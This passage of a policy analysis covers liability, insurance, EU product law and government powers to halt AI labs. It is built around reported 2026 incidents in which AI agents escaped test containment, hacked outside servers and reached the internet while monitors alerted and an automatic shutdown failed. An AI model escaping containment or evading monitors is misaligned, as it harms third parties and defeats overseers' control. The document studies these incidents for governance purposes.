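He contrasts this with Anthropic's 2024 call for California lawmakers to hold developers responsible for "causing actual catastrophes". He argues that liability that begins only after a catastrophe cannot deter the worst ones.

A simple example shows how the award might work. Suppose that an agent escapes from a test and does $10 million of damage. Experts estimate that each test of this kind has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe worth $1 trillion, and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident that ends up in court. The average catastrophic cost of a test is therefore $1 trillion ÷ 10,000, or $100 million. Since only one test in ten leads to a lawsuit, each lawsuit has to carry the cost of ten tests:

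punitive award = (chance of catastrophe × size of catastrophe) ÷ chance of a smaller accident = $100 million ÷ 0.1 = $1 billion

Including compensation for the actual damage, the lab would pay $1.01 billion. Before running the test, it would face an expected punitive cost of $100 million, equal to the risk it imposes on everyone else, so it would go ahead only if the test was worth that much.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, and the award depends heavily on it:

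| Assumed chance of catastrophe per test | Punitive award |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million |

Respected experts' estimates differ by at least a factor of a thousand. Weil accepts that courts would need better methods and wants safety researchers to develop them. Until they do, two juries could award damages a thousand times apart for the same escape.

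Weil's punitive awards may also be unconstitutional. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be lawful. In the example, that would limit the award to less than $100 million, but Weil's formula gives $1 billion. Courts can consider harm that might have happened, and in 1993 the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million award on a loss of $19,000. But it later limited this to potential harm to the plaintiff, not to anyone else. California also requires malice, oppression or fraud for punitive damages, whereas Weil's award depends on the risk.

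Bankruptcy limits how much harm punitive damages can cover. In the example, a smaller accident is 1,000 times as likely as a catastrophe. Weil says that with 1,000 such "warning shots" for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover disasters up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten warning shots, each award in the example would have to be $100 billion, which could bankrupt the lab and still go partly unpaid. Weil admits that his plan would probably fail in that case, and that labs might instead have to get approval before releasing a model.

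Weil concedes in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that a lab might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely. He would base the award mainly on harms whose prevention also reduces the catastrophic risk. Better containment would probably make both kinds of accident less likely, but training agents to avoid conspicuous break-ins might reduce only the small ones.

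Ramakrishnan adds that the threat of bankruptcy can weaken a developer's incentive to be careful. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways of releasing a model. Each carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion with one release and $5 trillion with the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it may as well choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release would improve its chance of persuading a jury that it was careful.

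Despite these objections, Weil is still right that a lab that pays only for actual damage has a financial reason to take near misses lightly. But his formula requires judgments that juries can't make, and a regulator could charge for escapes far more predictably by setting a fixed scale.

### Who would insure a lab

Compulsory insurance would help ensure victims get paid. It matters more for a contractor such as Irregular than for OpenAI, which could pay for a loss the size of July's itself. An insurer might also refuse to cover a hacking test until the lab proved that its machines were offline. In Harvard's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil proposes that the required cover grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. However, California does not allow insurers to cover punitive damages.

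Insurers, however, are moving towards excluding AI from their cover. Businesses used to rely on general policies that did not mention AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI. One of them removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and some other harms arising from generative AI (Carrier Management, 2026). Insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use such clauses.

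These exclusions would make little difference to a claim like Hugging Face's, because standard general liability policies already exclude most losses of electronic data. Cyber policies and policies for technology companies' errors are more relevant. Fenwick notes that they have traditionally covered data breaches and software failures involving AI, though insurers are now narrowing that cover too. A victim's cyber insurer might pay for the victim's recovery and then sue the lab in the victim's place, so the lab may face a lawsuit even if the victim is reluctant to sue.

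Nuclear liability law offers a model for risks that ordinary insurers avoid. Many countries make the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable for an accident and protect its suppliers from being sued. The operator must carry insurance, the law caps what it owes, and governments often provide further money. The US system, which dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, differs slightly. Each plant buys about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the reactor owners contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion. If the pool is not enough, Congress has promised to consider what else victims need.

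*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends strict, exclusive and capped liability for developers after a "Critical AI Occurrence". A cap would make the risk insurable. Exclusive liability would reduce litigation and, in cases like Irregular's, give victims a single company to claim from. The July attack might not qualify as a Critical AI Occurrence, though, because the paper's suggested criteria include a minimum loss.

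Weil rejects the cap. He says it makes sense if liability is meant to compensate victims, but not if it is meant to prevent catastrophes, because a developer can ignore any damage above the limit. He adds that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, while nobody yet knows how to make frontier AI safe. He is right that a cap is dangerous without strict safety rules. Nuclear operators also need a licence and face inspectors, and labs should not get the nuclear industry's financial protection without similar supervision.

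### Whether EU product law reaches an unreleased model

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defective product causes harm, its maker must pay even if the maker was not careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect if the maker refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

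None of this would help Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage or loss of data. The directive excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for work.

It would not reach OpenAI's prototype either. A maker escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the EU as part of a business. A claimant could argue that an agent's arrival on a European server is such a use, but this stretches the words even further than the Commission's similar argument under the AI Act. OpenAI did release GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, but the new rules cover only products that reach the market after 9 December. OpenAI could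 also argue that the copy it tested without safeguards was not the product it sold. US product liability has a similar gap, because it covers products that a company sells or distributes but not those it uses internally. Ramakrishnan illustrates this gap with the July escape.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, might have gone further by making it easier to sue under each country's ordinary fault-based law, which applies whether or not anyone has sold a product. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a proven fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

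It would not have settled which losses count, and European countries' laws differ on that. French law can allow compensation for a purely financial loss caused by carelessness. German law generally protects listed interests such as health and property, and covers purely financial loss only in special cases, such as the breach of a law meant to protect the victim. If an agent escaped from a test and broke into two similar companies, one in Paris and one in Berlin, the French company might be the only one able to make the lab pay.

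## Who can order a lab to stop

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be training offline found a gap in the company's network restrictions and began sending questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The system should then have shut the run down automatically, but did not. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It is hard to name anyone outside the company who could have ordered that pause if OpenAI had refused.

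### How OpenAI stopped itself

OpenAI had already paused once that summer. Right after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or might reach the internet, then restored each kind of work separately. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold. The new monitoring needed about a fifth as much computing power as the work it checked, and OpenAI said that securing its research systems had "incurred great cost and delays".

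The September escape was the first that OpenAI had reported since those changes (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would catch any attempt that succeeded. The monitors raised an alarm, but it did not stop the model. OpenAI's own limit for its most severe alerts was 30 minutes. Because staff knew about the escape and did not promptly end it, this was a loss of control, even though the model seems to have done little harm.

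OpenAI says the pause began on 20 September, but its incident report suggests that most of the work stopped later. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying it stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause everything else. OpenAI told the public on 25 September.

The changes that followed went further than August's. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and that its systems automatically pause the work if a model gets online. Staff can halt a model's output within 35 seconds, and output also stops if the control system itself goes down. Models must pass a safety review before they move from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI abandoned the training run that had escaped and planned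 a new one. It also set its strongest models to attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet among the findings. It is much better to discover these weaknesses in a drill than in a real incident, but they are a reason to doubt that the barriers are now complete.

OpenAI moved quickly and made real sacrifices, but it decided by itself what to pause, what would count as a repair and when to restart. Its promise to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards is voluntary (Fortune, 2026). On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra might have reached that level for cybersecurity. By 11 September, it had launched GPT-6 Astra (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).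 OpenAI may well have met its own conditions in those five weeks, but no regulator had to confirm that it had.

Anthropic also decided for itself whether to pause. In August it argued that its safeguards were strong enough to make a pause unnecessary (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*), but by 2 September it had paused some training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

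### Who could have ordered the pause

| Authority | Closest thing to a power to stop a lab | Does it reach a model used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | The Federal Trade Commission can ask a court to stop unfair or deceptive practices | Yes, if it can prove the practice harms or deceives consumers |
| US states | Attorneys general can sue under general laws | Yes, through a court |
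| Courts | Injunctions | Yes |
| EU | The AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model | Disputed |
| UK | Ministers can make emergency regulations in a grave crisis | Yes, for work done in Britain |
| China | Regulators can suspend public AI services | Not under its main generative AI rules, though officials have other means |

No US agency licenses AI training or can halt it the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can halt a reactor. A president cannot simply order a lab to stop, either. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act that required labs to share safety test results, but that law is mainly for getting companies to produce things, and President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

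The Federal Trade Commission has a more useful power. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid was using the technology in its own shops, not selling it, so the precedent could extend to a lab's internal tests. But the commission would have to prove substantial injury to consumers or a deceptive claim, which would take months. There is also little political will to act. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes Trump as saying during the September pause that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

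California's SB 53 authorizes fines but does not provide for an order to stop. A more ambitious bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have the ability to shut a model down completely before they began training it, and would have let the attorney general ask a court to intervene. New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban would not have covered a model still in the lab.

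Delaware and California have unusual influence over OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, their attorneys general obtained a commitment that its board-level safety committee could block a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it. The committee can also require other safety measures, which might include stopping a test. But its members are OpenAI directors, and the attorneys general cannot give them orders.

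A court can order a company to stop almost any unlawful conduct, whether or not the company has released a product. California's lawsuit against OpenAI asks for such an order. According to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), the state argues that internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from unsafe experiments. RubyGems, the software registry that OpenAI's agents used, suspended new registrations for several days in May, according to the complaint. If that was a response to the agents, an outside organization had to close part of its service because nobody had stopped OpenAI's test.

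Judges can act before a trial if the danger is urgent. California courts presume that the public interest outweighs a company's losses when the state is likely to win and is enforcing a law that provides for injunctions. But the process can still be slow. In 2020 the state sued Uber and Lyft in the same San Francisco court, partly under the same Unfair Competition Law that it is using against OpenAI. It took about three months to win a preliminary injunction, whereas OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. An appeal then delayed the order until voters had changed the underlying law.

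The EU AI Office's powers may not cover a model that has never been on the market. Its leverage over a US prototype is mostly indirect, in that a lab that defied the office would risk its European business.

Britain has relied on cooperation. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, UK government guidance from 2023, asks companies to be ready to pause development if they lack the safeguards they promised. The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement and cannot give a lab orders. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers emergency powers, including the power to prohibit specified activities, if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Those powers would cover unreleased models at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, but the July attack would probably have fallen well short of that threshold.

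China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend services, but exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Chinese officials have many other ways to stop a company. In 2021 the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi, days after Didi listed its shares in New York. It is hard to imagine a Chinese lab continuing a test after officials told it to stop, but officials may not know about the test.

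### What Congress could change

Of the proposals, the duty-of-care bill senators have been negotiating comes closest to a power to stop a lab. It would let the Commerce secretary demand evidence that AI companies had taken precautions. Stan reported that it would also let the federal government block unsafe models. To apply to a case like July's, the bill would have to cover training and testing as well as release.

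Licensing would go further by requiring permission in advance. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. A 2025 bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes close. It would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing an advanced system, but it has not become law. A licence to release a model would again miss the stage at which the 2026 escapes happened. A licence for hacking tests with safeguards off would fit the problem better and apply to far fewer projects.

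OpenAI has recently moved back towards the idea. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a lab continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company now proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and developers would have to prove their safeguards at each new threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not say where the first threshold would be or how a lab would pass it.

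Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would cover work inside a lab. Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the list of traits is so broad that it covers existing products. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

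In August, Forkast also listed a "Kill Switch Act" among the bills before Congress. OpenAI's automatic shutdown did not work in September, which shows the risk of relying on a kill switch.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

Congress might also remove powers that the states have now. Senators voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Both the Senate draft and the FRONTIER Act would override state AI rules. There is a decent case for this, because a lab cannot sensibly pause a training run in one state and continue it in another. But California's suit relies on nuisance and unfair competition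 laws, which are old and apply to every business. If Congress overrode those too, without giving a federal agency the power to stop a lab, it would remove the most practical way to stop one in the US.

### The argument for a mandatory stop

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has said that labs that cannot control their systems should shut down, as TechSpot reported. A temporary stop is a more modest demand, and the argument for it runs roughly as follows:

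1. If a model escapes and staff cannot promptly stop it, the lab was wrong about at least one of its safeguards.
2. Until the lab has found and fixed what failed, the same thing can happen again.
3. The next escape could do much more damage, mostly to people who never agreed to the risk.
4. Waiting costs the lab money and time, so it may restart too early.
5. A short stop costs far less than a serious repeat.
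6. Someone other than the lab should therefore be able to make it stop, and decide when it may restart.

It is hard to dispute that a lab was wrong about its safeguards, since OpenAI said in September that it had been wrong about its network restrictions. There is also good evidence that a repeat is a danger, because agents got out again within a day of the July restart. That repeat also shows the limits of a stop, since a lab can fix the weakness it knows about and miss another.

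Greater damage is less certain, since the known escapes have mostly wasted time and money. But more capable models are coming, and a regulator can require a company to understand its last accident before risking another, even if the regulator doesn't expect a catastrophe.

In July, when few people knew anything was wrong, OpenAI waited two days before restarting. It waited much longer after the attack became a public scandal. Condon reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again. Its leaders may have learned from July, but a rule should not depend on that or on how closely journalists are watching.

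Whether a stop does more good than harm depends mostly on how much it covers. Switching off ChatGPT because an unreleased model had escaped would harm hundreds of millions of users without making anyone safer. There is good reason to stop the model involved and any training or tests that rely on the safeguard that failed.

### What might go wrong

People often object that if one lab pauses, its rivals will carry on. This is a good reason not to expect a lab to stop voluntarily, and Anthropic relied on it when it dropped its own promise to pause. Altman has discussed a joint pause with his staff, but rivals may not agree to one, and TechSpot reports that his support for Anthropic's call to slow down has helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Competitors can break antitrust law by agreeing to hold back their products. A government order avoids that legal problem. It would also apply to any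 lab that had a similar accident, which gives every lab a reason to prevent one.

A US rule would not bind Chinese labs. Trump says America is leading China "by a lot". If so, it could stop for two weeks and keep its lead, though perhaps not for a year. A foreign lab's continued training also would not help someone whose server had been hacked. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their September meeting to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. OpenAI supports international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", which would eventually be better than each country acting alone.

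Ordering a stop takes less expertise than judging whether a model is safe, which matters because critics are also right that governments have few people who understand frontier models. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, and it did not need to find a fault in the reactor. An official who knows that a model reached someone else's server, and that staff took hours to halt it, knows enough to order a short stop, though expertise matters much more when the lab asks to restart.

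The most serious difficulty is that fear of a shutdown could discourage reporting. The staff who let the June run continue might have been even less willing to report the problem if that meant stopping the whole company's research. Lawyers might also advise a lab to describe an escape as an ordinary security fault. A rule could reduce this risk by counting a lab's own pause towards the stop, so that a lab that halts and reports at once loses little or no extra time. A lab that hides an escape should face a much longer stop, though regulators would need access to complete logs to make that threat believable. Some staff would still keep quiet, so the stop should never extend automatically to the whole company.

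A government could also issue a stop order to punish a lab it disliked. The official issuing the order should therefore have to name the incident and the failed safeguard in writing, and the lab should be able to challenge the order before a judge within days.

### When a lab may restart

In September OpenAI set its own two conditions for restarting, which were to confirm that the gap was closed and to run more tests in which people or models tried to break out. Those were sensible but, judging by the timeline of that escape, incomplete. A lab whose automatic shutdown has failed should also have to show in a live drill that the shutdown now works, hand over a full record of what the model reached, and show that it has warned the owners of any outside systems involved.

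On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced four outside evaluators for its pre-release tests (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). Such evaluators could do much of the technical work of judging the evidence for a restart. But a public body should choose them and make the final decision, because OpenAI is free to reject the advice of an evaluator that answers only to OpenAI.

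The decision also needs a deadline. Peach Bottom's first reactor did not restart for more than two years. The US grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes that killed 346 people, even though the design had an identifiable fault. AI models change so quickly that a stop of similar length would amount to a ban. A reasonable rule might give the regulator two weeks to decide after receiving complete evidence. If it missed the deadline, the stop would lapse unless a judge extended it. This rule would favour the lab when officials are slow, but it would give the lab no reason to delay submitting evidence and would prevent the regulator from keeping a model off indefinitely by doing nothing.

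The 737 MAX also shows why more than one authority should be able to act. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash and the EU the day after that. The US regulator, which had certified the plane, waited another day.

### Planning for an emergency

A regulator's order would have been far too slow for the two and a half hours on 20 September. Officials need to know before an emergency whom to call, what they may demand and which computers to switch off.

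Published plans cover only parts of this question. A 2016 presidential directive on major cyber incidents puts the FBI in charge of pursuing the attacker and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping victims. Both roles would be useful in a case like Hugging Face's, but the directive does not let either agency shut down a lab's systems. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federal incident-response teams and playbooks to take account of AI. China's national emergency plan, revised the same year, lists AI security among the risks that officials must monitor.

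*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, found gaps in the US government's ability to detect, prevent and respond to three kinds of threat, including a powerful AI system escaping human control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Elika Somani and colleagues at RAND argued that labs and governments should agree on warning signs and on how to escalate an alarm.

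A workable plan would give every frontier lab a government contact who answers at any hour, and would include the companies that run the data centres. OpenAI's test machines were in the cloud, so the hosting company might have been able to cut them off if OpenAI could not. Officials would need a legal basis for asking, and the host would need to know which machines to stop without also shutting down other customers' systems, such as a hospital's records. If a model had already copied itself elsewhere, shutting down the lab would not be enough, and officials would have to work with hosting companies in several countries.

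Most of these steps can be rehearsed. Nuclear regulators make plant operators practise for accidents with local authorities, and a lab could run a similar drill by raising a false alarm and timing everyone's response. OpenAI's staff took three minutes to acknowledge the September alert. A drill might have shown them beforehand that the automatic shutdown did not work.
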